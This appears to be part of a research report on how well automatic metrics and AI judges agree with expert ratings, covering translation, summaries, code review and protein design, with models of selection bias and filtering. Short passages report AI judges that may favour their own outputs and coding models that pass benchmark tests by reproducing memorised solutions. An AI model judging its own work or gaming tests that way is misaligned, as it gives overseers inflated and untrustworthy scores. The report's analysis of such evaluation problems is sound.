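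TransRubric's consistency probably explains some of this. The ten annotators' scores for a given translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for TransRubric. An erratic rater will get many close pairs wrong even if they understand the texts very well. Averaging several annotators' scores would remove a lot of that noise. TransRubric still matched the experts' choice in only 59.9% of pairs, when a coin toss would match it in about half.

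The comparison comes out differently when the faults are obvious to a person. Lavie and colleagues looked at catastrophic translations, which they defined as those that the first human rater gave less than 10 out of 100. They measured how well metrics and a second human rater could find these, using a score (F1) that penalises both misses and false alarms:

| Translation from English into | Second human rater | Best automatic result |
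|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 86% | 74% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% |

Many of the worst Serbian translations used the Latin alphabet instead of the required Cyrillic, and many of the worst Arabic ones were in standard written Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Anyone who reads these languages would notice such mistakes immediately. For Icelandic, where the failures were less clear-cut, GPT-4.1 agreed with the first rater more closely than the second rater did.

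On more open-ended writing, AI judges again did much better at ranking systems than at comparing single answers. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), 16 systems answered requests such as writing a news article about a new shopping complex. Native speakers in ten languages rated the answers from 1 to 7, and AI judges followed the same instructions. Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 each put 95% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the human raters. On pairs of single answers to the same request, they agreed with the raters only 56% and 57% of the time. The judges also had to recognise ties, which are common on a seven-point scale, so these percentages are further above chance than they appear.

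Results were worse for summaries of customer reviews. GPT-4.1 ordered 91% of the system pairs correctly but agreed with people on only 51% of the individual comparisons, and it gave perfect marks to nearly all the summaries from several systems. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the accurate system rankings came partly from properties of the text that the judges were not supposed to assess. If so, a new system with those properties could rise in the ranking without writing better summaries.

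Reviewing scientific papers is a harder test because the reviewer has to know what other people have already done. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed the use of AI in research up to June 2026 in *AI for Auto-Research*. They found that automated reviews can be coherent yet lenient, and that authors can manipulate them. Even the leading models could not reliably judge whether an idea was new. A fluent review can therefore be accurate about everything in the paper but miss a reason to reject it, such as the idea not being new.

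All these figures depend heavily on which model does the rating and how researchers test it. In *MultiTalk* (2026), a study of conversational speech systems, ratings by the open model Gemma-4-31B correlated with human ratings at 0.84 or higher on 100 samples. But those samples came from five systems, so the correlation partly reflects differences between the systems, not just the model's ability to judge one output against another. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that ratings by two much smaller models, small enough to run on a personal computer, correlated with human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34.

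A newer model is not necessarily a better judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested how well two generations of Gemini judged whether Romanian answers were faithful to their sources. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people 86% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 82%. The difference might be due to chance, but it gives the editor a reason to check any judge she uses on a sample of her own summaries, and to check again when the model changes.

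### Known biases of AI judges

Correlation doesn't show whether a judge's scores are all too high or too low by the same amount, because adding 20 points to every score doesn't change the correlation. But those 20 points matter a great deal if the editor discards everything below 60. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, one of the small models rated outputs 23 points higher than people did on average, and the other nearly 10 points higher. In the air traffic experiment by Ghazanfari and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored too low, and the expert's overall marks were higher by 0.79 points out of 5. The gap was only 0.40 for replies that GPT-5.5 had rated highly, but 1.44 for those it had rated poorly. A judge like this will produce few false accepts but many false rejects.

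An AI judge can rate an answer higher for being longer, even when the extra words add nothing. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) took answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the same list. Two of the three models tested picked the padded answer more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4, then the strongest, did so less than 10% of the time. The editor can check for this bias without experts by seeing whether her judge's scores rise with the number of words.

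The same team found that the order of the answers affected the verdict. When they showed the models two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only about two thirds of the time, and the other two models did so less than half the time. All three models are long out of date, but developers still guard against the problem. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that compares translations in pairs and is told to ignore which one is labelled A. Running each comparison in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie is more dependable, but it doubles the number of comparisons.

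AI judges may also favour writing that resembles their own. Kocmi and colleagues list this self-bias among the concerns that arose as AI judges replaced older metrics, and the results in *Hy-MT3* are consistent with it. The Tencent team compared translation models using TransRubric, and one of its two judges was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Among models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself came first with 94.1, about two points ahead of the next. The team also used a second metric, GEMBA, with a judge from OpenAI. On that one DeepSeek's model came fourth:

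| Translation model | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.1 | 82.7 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.1 | 82.8 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 91.8 | 83.3 |

The two metrics use different instructions as well as different judges, so this doesn't prove self-preference. DeepSeek's translations may really be better in ways that only TransRubric picks up. But a buyer who saw only the first column would have no reason to suspect that the winning model had helped to score the translations.

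Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the two small models' scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, but only 0.28 and 0.34 with people's scores, so some of the models' agreement was probably shared error. Averaging their scores would reduce random error but not the mistakes they share.

### Building a metric from 80 ratings

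The studies so far measured how well an existing metric agreed with people. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) instead builds metrics to agree with a small set of human ratings. The program starts from a description of the task and some rated outputs. It uses a language model to propose criteria, such as whether a product description mentions the price, and turns them into 17 AI judges. It then adds these judges to a collection of 48 existing metrics, including BLEU.

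The program then selects the 30 metrics whose descriptions seem most relevant and scores the rated outputs with them. A statistical method called partial least squares finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most closely with the human ratings. It suits cases where there are nearly as many metrics as ratings and many of the metrics overlap. The program keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, fits the combination again and drops any newly generated judge whose weight is negative.

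Like COMET, the program learns the weights in a total score from people's ratings. The editor would not need to rate many summaries, because the improvement levelled off at about 80 ratings in the three datasets where the team varied the number.

The resulting metrics beat an ordinary AI judge on all five tasks when the team used the open model Qwen3-32B:

| Task | Human rating | Ordinary AI judge | AutoMetrics |
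|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 1 to 100 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot answers | 1 to 5 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Completing code | Accepted or rejected | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 1 to 5 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The figures are correlations based only on order. For simplified sentences, where ties are rare, a correlation of 0.32 means getting about 66% of pairs right, compared with about 65% for the ordinary judge. Yes-or-no ratings limit how high this kind of correlation can go, so the result for code isn't directly comparable. Code is still the task closest to usefulness as this report defines it, because the rating records whether a programmer accepted the suggestion. The combined metric predicted acceptance only weakly. With GPT-4o-mini as the model instead, the correlation for travel plans was slightly below zero, but that dataset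 had only 72 rated examples in all, so the estimates for it are very uncertain.

The same metrics did much better on an easier test. Ryan and colleagues had a language model deliberately damage outputs from three of the tasks, and their metrics scored the damaged version lower 81% to 98% of the time, depending on the task. A metric can therefore be quite reliable at detecting damaged outputs but still poor at ranking undamaged ones. They also found that metrics built with one language model worked less well when another model ran them, and they recommend rebuilding the metrics whenever a better model comes out.

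## Why does the output with the highest score often disappoint?

If the editor prints the highest-scoring of her hundred summaries without reading it, it will usually be less useful than its score suggested. Picking the highest of many imperfect scores is enough to cause this, even when nobody has tried to game the score and no developer has trained a system to raise it.

### The top scorer among a hundred

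A small model shows how large the disappointment is. Let U be the usefulness of a summary and M its score, both on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Assume that U and M follow a joint bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution) with correlation r. Then

U = rM + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z is another bell-curve variable with the same average and standard deviation, unrelated to M. Because Z averages 0 at every score, a summary with score m has an expected usefulness of r times m.

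The highest of n scores is the largest of n draws from a bell curve, so its expected value depends only on n. For n = 100, it is about 2.5. The expected usefulness of the top-scoring summary is r times that, or about 1.25 when r = 0.5, which is roughly how well ROUGE-L agreed with the AI judge on single air traffic replies. The usefulness of the most useful summary is the largest of 100 draws of U, so its expected value is also about 2.5.

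| Summaries to choose from | Most useful one | Top scorer if r = 0.5 | Top scorer if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 3.08 |

An expected usefulness of 1.25 is still a decent result. The top scorer is more useful than a random summary more than 80% of the time. To do as well without a metric, the editor would have to read about six random summaries and print the best. But on average, about 17 of the other 99 summaries are more useful than the top scorer, and about 8% of the time the top scorer is less useful than the average summary.

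The output with the highest score often disappoints because its score is partly due to luck. A summary's score depends on its usefulness and on everything else that affects the metric, such as whether it happens to use the same words as the reference. To come first out of a hundred, a summary usually needs both to be in its favour. In this model, usefulness accounts for r² of the top score on average and error for the rest. With r = 0.5, 0.63 of the 2.5 points come from usefulness and 1.88 from error. The error is luck only from the editor's point of view. A word-matching metric makes the same error every time it scores the same summary, so running it again won't help.

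The correlation between score and usefulness is weaker among the best candidates, as expected from range restriction, but in this model the slope stays the same. Another point of score adds r points of expected usefulness at the top of the range, as it does in the middle. If the editor has only the scores, she therefore can't do better than to print the candidate with the highest one.

### The optimizer's curse

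*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the recommended option tends to be too high.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example. Three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

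Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the effect is general. If C is the option with the highest estimate and B is the option that is truly best, then C's estimate is at least as high as B's and its true value is no higher. C's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as B's. B is the best option whatever the estimates turn out to be, so its error averages zero. C's error must then average zero or more.

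The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. If the three true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the original paper, which gave the two disappointments as 0.22 and 0.05. An editor choosing among competent summaries of the same meeting is closer to the high-disappointment end of this range, because the summaries' true values are close together.

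The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a choice can be right even when it disappoints, because the disappointment comes from an overoptimistic estimate of what it would deliver. The editor who can't read any summaries should print the one with the highest score, but she should expect a usefulness of 1.25 from it rather than 2.5.

### Shrinking the scores

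Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates as noisy and combining them with a prior estimate, meaning what the analyst would have expected before seeing them. When usefulness and error both follow bell curves, this amounts to moving each score towards the average:

adjusted score = average + k × (score − average)

Here k is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the metric's errors. Suppose the summaries' true quality averages 60 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 10. Then k is 0.5, and the editor should expect a summary with a top score of 95 to have a true quality of 77.5.

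Shrinking the scores doesn't change the order of the summaries if the metric is equally accurate on all of them, but it can if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one summary scores 90 but has an unusual format, for which the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 15. Another scores 85 in a format where the standard deviation is only 5. The first score shrinks to about 69 and the second to 80, so the editor should print the second summary.

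Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a more extreme example. Usefulness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a coin toss determines whether the score is 10 points too high or 10 points too low. An output that scores 10.5 almost certainly has a usefulness of 0.5, because the alternative is 20.5. By the same reasoning, an output that scores −8 has a usefulness of 2 and is the better choice. Someone who knows how the errors arise can work out almost exactly how useful each output is, while someone who takes the highest score passes over outputs whose scores were too low. With two outputs, taking the highest score halves the expected usefulness of the choice, from 0.56 to 0.28. With a hundred, the loss is much smaller, because the best of the fifty or so outputs whose scores were too high still averages about 2.25, compared with 2.5 for the best of all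 hundred.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's condition that the adjustment requires understanding the uncertainty in both the estimates and the true values. This is difficult because the scores alone show only the two combined. If the editor's scores have a standard deviation of 14, true quality and error might each have a standard deviation of 10, and she should shrink the scores by half. But if nearly all of the spread is true quality, she should hardly shrink them at all. To find out which is the case, she needs an expert to rate a sample of the summaries.

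Ben-Haim objects to the remedy for this reason, asking where the necessary probability distributions would come from. One answer is to estimate them from many similar cases. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this for collections of experiments and lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments. The editor could use summaries of past meetings in the same way, provided an expert had rated them and the summarising program had not changed much since.

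### When extreme scores are mostly errors

If a metric's errors follow a bell curve, an error of more than four standard deviations in a summary's favour happens only about once in 30,000 summaries. Other kinds of error have heavy tails, so extreme values are much more common. With heavy-tailed errors, an extremely high score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme usefulness.

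To see how this affects the editor's choice, we can keep the earlier model with r = 0.5 but suppose that one summary in a hundred has a quirk that adds a huge and variable amount to its score. The quirk might be a stray string of characters that the metric handles badly, which can occur in good and poor summaries alike. Or the program might have copied out the full minutes instead of summarising them. ROUGE would give this a high score, just as it gave its highest score to the full news stories in the study by Hobson and colleagues. This second quirk occurs mainly in poor summaries, so we assume that the summaries it affects have an average usefulness of −1.

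| Summaries to choose from | Top scorer, no quirks | Quirks unrelated to usefulness | Quirks in poor summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

With 100 summaries, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none has the quirk, and the top scorer is then as good as before. Otherwise, the summary with the largest quirk gets the highest score, and on average it is only as useful as other summaries with quirks. The more summaries the editor generates, the more likely it is that the top scorer has the quirk. In the last column, once she has a hundred summaries, she would do better to pick one at random.

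*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves results of this kind for more general errors. It assumes that the score equals the goal plus an error that is independent of the goal, and it considers outputs whose score exceeds a rising threshold. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the only harm is that range restriction lowers the correlation between score and goal, and this happens extremely slowly. The result is different if the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, in which doubling the size of an error always divides its probability by the same factor. As the threshold rises, the average goal of the outputs above it first rises and then falls back to what it would be with no selection.

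For errors like these, they offer a rough rule of keeping at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the outputs. With a correlation of r = 0.9, that means keeping no fewer than the top 49%, and selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. However, the rule depends on the goal having an upper limit. In one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law but has a thinner tail than the error, the harm appeared only when selecting around the best one in four million.

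Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved similar results for cases where usefulness has no upper limit. If the error is independent of usefulness and has a thin enough tail, the average usefulness of the outputs above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of usefulness, this average eventually falls back to the average for all outputs.

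### When the top scorer is worse than a random pick

If a metric's errors are independent of usefulness, picking the output with the highest score may be no better than picking at random, but it can't be worse on average. Such errors are equally likely to favour any output, so a more useful output is always at least as likely to come first as a less useful one. The top scorer can be worse on average than a random pick only if the errors depend on usefulness, as in the last column of the table.

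In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied errors that depend on usefulness. When usefulness and error jointly follow a bell curve and usefulness varies more than the error, usefulness keeps rising with the score threshold even if the two are correlated. In another case, usefulness follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the errors follow a power law, with the largest errors tending to fall on the least useful outputs. Average usefulness then falls towards its minimum of 0 as the threshold rises. With one choice of settings, the average score is 3 and about one output in 400 scores above 20. By their formula, the average usefulness of those outputs is about 1/400. They built this case to show that such a collapse is possible, and it does not establish how often real metrics behave this way.

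El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a less contrived example, a simulated program that recommends content to a user. They generated 100,000 versions of the program and scored each by an estimate of the user's satisfaction. The estimate's only error was to understate how far people's tastes drift towards what they have already seen. Its correlation with actual satisfaction was 0.8, which would be very good for most of the metrics in this report. The version with the highest score had an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best version had 56,539.

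Thin-tailed errors can also cause this if they are larger for poor outputs. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse questions with right and wrong answers, where a program scores n answers and submits the top one. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve within each group, and that wrong answers score lower on average but have a wider spread. With few answers to choose from, the higher average of the right answers decides the result. With very many, the wider spread of the wrong answers does. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

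n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the average scores are 1 point apart and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, this happens at about 260 answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.4, it happens at about 23. So a fairly small change in the spread can determine whether generating a hundred answers is wise.

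### How to tell which case applies

Most evidence from real metrics is about reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. Kwa and colleagues found that one such model's scores for 16,000 machine-written texts roughly followed a bell curve. This suggests that the errors also have thin tails, but they caution that the errors are probably not independent of usefulness. Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to mathematics and programming problems with 10,000 answers each. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, the pattern that eventually makes selection harmful.

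*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm directly and found it rare. The study tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. In the worst, choosing the top-scoring program out of 32 gave a correct one 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random. The two studies are compatible, because a wider spread among wrong answers may not matter until there are far more than 32 to choose from.

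In these tests, ordinary accuracy at ranking answers predicted where limiting the number of answers would help. It scored 0.97, against 0.98 for a measure designed for the purpose, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spread of the scores, which anyone can compute without expert ratings, did no better than chance. Gui and colleagues also suggest taking answers known to be poor and counting how many score above each level. If each extra point of score divides that count by a larger factor than the last, the errors behave like a bell curve, and if the factor gets smaller, they have a heavy tail. This method assumes independent errors, so it would not reveal that the metric is most erratic on poor answers.

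The editor can learn most by having an expert rate the top scorers. If she had 50 random summaries rated instead, there is a 61% chance that none would have the one-in-a-hundred quirk, in which case she would measure a correlation of about 0.5 and notice nothing wrong. But a summary with the quirk wins in 63% of batches of a hundred. If she generates a hundred summaries for each of five past meetings and reads the top scorer from each batch, the chance that at least one has the quirk is over 99%, and a copied set of minutes is easy to recognise. She should also read a random summary from each batch to check that the top scorers are better.

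If a test finds no decline among the top scorers, that result applies only to batches of about the size tested. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can rule out a decline in larger sets, because a fault that affects one output in 100,000 will probably not appear in a much smaller set. If the editor later generates ten thousand summaries per meeting, she has to test the top scorers again.

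## When does a score work as a first filter?

A filter can save an expert most of her reading even if most of what it passes is no good. Suppose 1,000 outputs include 50 useful ones, and a filter keeps 90% of the useful outputs and 20% of the rest:

| | Passed | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not useful | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

The expert reads 235 outputs instead of 1,000, about three quarters fewer, and misses five useful ones. Four in five of the outputs she reads are still not useful, but that is acceptable because she was going to read them anyway. Someone who published everything that passed the filter would publish 190 bad outputs along with the 45 good ones.

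The filter multiplies the odds that an output is useful by 90/20, or 4.5. Here the odds start at 50 to 950 and end at 45 to 190. If half of the outputs had been useful, the same filter would have passed 450 useful ones and 100 others, making 82% of the passed outputs useful. We can therefore learn little about a filter from the share of useful outputs among those it passes unless we also know the share before filtering.

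Suppose the expert lowers the threshold so that the filter keeps 98% of the useful outputs and 40% of the rest. She reads 429 outputs and finds 49 useful ones. Finding the four extra useful outputs takes 194 more readings, or about 49 each, compared with about five each under the stricter threshold. The extra reading may be worthwhile for a laboratory looking for a new drug, but it isn't for an editor who needs one good summary.

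### The best of ten

In the bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.5, the newspaper editor who prints the highest-scoring of her hundred summaries without reading it can expect a usefulness of about 1.25. She could instead read the ten highest-scoring summaries and print the best of them.

The ten highest scores out of a hundred average about 1.73, so these summaries have an average usefulness of half that, or 0.87. Their usefulness still varies a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.89, because the score predicts only a quarter of the variance. The best of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the summary she prints has an expected usefulness of 0.87 + 1.54 × 0.89, or about 2.2.

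| Summaries she reads | If she picks them at random | If she takes the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Without the score, she would have to read about fifty summaries to do as well as she does by reading the top ten. Reading the other ninety too would add only 0.3.

These figures assume that the editor judges usefulness without error. If her ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with usefulness, she would get about 1.9 from the top ten and 2.0 from all hundred, so an expert who makes errors loses even less by filtering.

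The most useful of the hundred summaries is among the ten highest-scoring only about half the time. When it isn't, the editor rarely loses much, because the ten usually include one that is nearly as good. But a filter this strict would be a bad idea if one output in a batch were worth far more than all the others.

Reading ten summaries also protects the editor from flukes. When one poor summary in a hundred had a quirk that hugely raised its score, such as being a copy of the full minutes, the top scorer was on average worse than a random pick. An editor who reads the top ten of 100 summaries will typically find one copy of the minutes and can choose among the other nine with almost no loss. But if the program writes 1,000 summaries and she still reads only ten, more than half the time all ten will be copies of the minutes. She has to read more summaries than there are flukes, so the number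 she reads must grow with the batch.

### Code that passes its tests

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often experts accept code that passes automatic tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers had checked for fairness. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. The maintainers came from the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They accepted or rejected each change as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

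To allow for inconsistency among the maintainers, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided all acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would score 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points before it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good changes equally often whoever wrote them. Even with it, maintainers would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the tests.

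Maintainers rejected some of the changes over style or project standards, which the tests aren't designed to measure. In other cases, they found that the change did not solve the problem or that it broke other code, which the tests should have detected.

METR also checked whether the tests reject valid changes. The maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change on only one problem. These figures suggest that the tests discard little good work but pass a lot of bad work, so they are a decent filter but a poor way to select outputs. The finding that they discard little good work is less certain, because METR did not pick the 31 changes at random, and even in a random sample, one in 27 would be compatible with a true wrongful rejection rate of up to about 19%.

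The study covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human-written changes, which would have raised the 68% and exaggerated the gap. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

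An earlier METR study, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, shows which faults the tests catch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the original developers. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the changes, and none was ready to merge. They recorded how many had each kind of fault:

| Fault | Failed the tests (11 changes) | Passed the tests (4 changes) |
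|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

The last column has only four changes, so the percentages are very rough, but the pattern makes sense. The tests filtered out code that did not work and had little effect on the other faults. METR estimated that a change that had passed would take 26 minutes on average to repair, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had needed for the whole task. These changes would still have been useful to a developer who expected to repair them.

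Both studies used models that are now old. The newest in the March study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR suggested that better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems. The best later evidence comes from Cognition, a company that sells AI coding tools. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) described 150 tasks for which maintainers listed what a change would need before they would merge it. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and the others get a weighted total. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. The tasks are deliberately hard, so these figures don't measure the gap between tests and maintainers, but they show that a much newer model still had difficulty meeting maintainers' standards.

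In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results for current models. Models were still weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Nobody has repeated the March study with these models, so the current size of the gap is unknown.

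Code reviewers don't treat passing automatic checks as enough to accept a change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for an explanation, if it had passed the project's automatic checks. For changes that tidy up code without altering what it does, 146 reviewers were less willing if an AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. These ratings reflect trust in the author as much as the quality of the code.

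A maintainer's approval is also only a proxy for usefulness. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which AI systems had tried to make software faster. Measurements showed that 18 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. Such a test can't filter anything, since it passes with or without the improvement. Lu and colleagues check for this by running a model's new tests on the original code, where they should fail.

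### Tests that reject correct work

METR's rate of one wrongly rejected problem in 27 looks very low beside the results of an audit OpenAI had published a month earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems from the same benchmark that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct solution did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned.

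One problem was to add support for type hints (notes about what kind of data a function expects) to a program that draws diagrams of code. The original developer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution fails if it calls the function something else or does without it.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. Its 59.4% is 82 problems, about 16% of the full 500, which is within the margin of error for METR's small check. Flawed tests also don't reject every valid solution. Some models guess the expected function name, and others know it because the original code was in their training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some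 problems or solutions from memory, and that models that had seen a problem were more likely to pass. In those cases, the filter selects for familiarity with the answer rather than correctness.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, as before, and others cover so little of the requested feature that incomplete work can pass. Human reviewers considered low coverage the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A test suite can therefore accept many faulty solutions on one task and reject many correct ones on another, and its overall pass rate won't reveal either problem.

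### A filter that raised success in protein design

Protein design is a good field for measuring what a filter achieves because laboratories can check directly whether a design works. Binders are proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell, and can be the starting point for drugs. A computer can produce millions of designs, but only a small fraction bind.

Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023), in *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, filtered designs with AlphaFold2, a program that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. For each design, AlphaFold2 predicted how the binder and its target would fit together and estimated the error in their predicted relative position. Designs with an estimated error below 10 passed. The team first tried this on about a million designs that a laboratory had already tested, and the estimated error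 identified the binders very effectively for five of the ten targets.

They then generated about 2 million designs for each of four new targets. For each target, they tested roughly 15,000 designs that had passed an older, physics-based filter and 5,000 that had passed AlphaFold2. The older filter's group contained binders for two targets, and on those the AlphaFold2 group had success rates 8 and 30 times higher. For the other two targets, only the AlphaFold2 group contained binders. Each target yielded between one and 17 successes in all, so the multiples are imprecise, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

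Even with the new filter, fewer than 1% of the tested designs bound their targets. A laboratory that tested only the top-scoring design for each target would probably have found none that bound. The filter was useful because the team could test thousands of designs and needed only a few to work.

Success rates have since risen a great deal. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which AI models ran whole design projects and delivered 30 ranked designs for each target. The models ranked designs mainly by a score that combined several structure predictors. Anthropic had already checked this score on 3,532 designs with known results, including 391 binders. Laboratories then tested all 30 designs in each ranking, so the experiment shows how well the score works both for choosing designs and for filtering them.

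The score helped predict whether a design would bind. The first-ranked design bound in 20 of the 41 rankings (49%), compared with 28% of all the designs in those rankings. Testing the top five in each ranking would have found at least one binder in 27 rankings. Among the designs that bound, however, the score had a correlation of only 0.16 with how tightly they bound, so it was almost useless for finding the strongest binder.

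The right score and its accuracy vary from one use to another. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* compared more than 200 measurements on 3,766 tested designs. The best single score had 1.4 times the average precision of a commonly used one, but performance differed between targets. Average precision measures how well a score ranks binders above non-binders. For antibodies, *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* attributes low success rates to a weak filter. One of its designs attached to the target in the wrong orientation, an error the newer AlphaFold3 would have detected.

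Filters also look better when researchers choose them after seeing the results. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* reports a competition in which 707 of 12,000 designs, or 6%, produced the intended response in immune cells. The organisers identified features of successful designs, and filtering by those features would have nearly doubled that rate. Because they found the features in the same data, the improvement on a new set of designs could well be smaller.

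### Conditions for a safe filter

An expert can discard a useless output that the filter accepts after one reading, but never sees a useful output that it rejects. A filter is therefore safe only if it rejects few useful outputs, however few useless ones it accepts.

The easiest way to measure false rejects is to run the filter on outputs that experts already know to be good. Before scoring new designs, the models in Anthropic's experiment checked that they could identify known binders of each target by the score. Lu and colleagues had each coding task's author write a valid solution that differed from the standard one, to see whether it would fail, and a deliberately wrong or incomplete one, to see whether it would pass. If an editor runs 50 good summaries from past meetings through her filter and all of them pass, the filter's false-reject rate for summaries like those is probably below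 6%.

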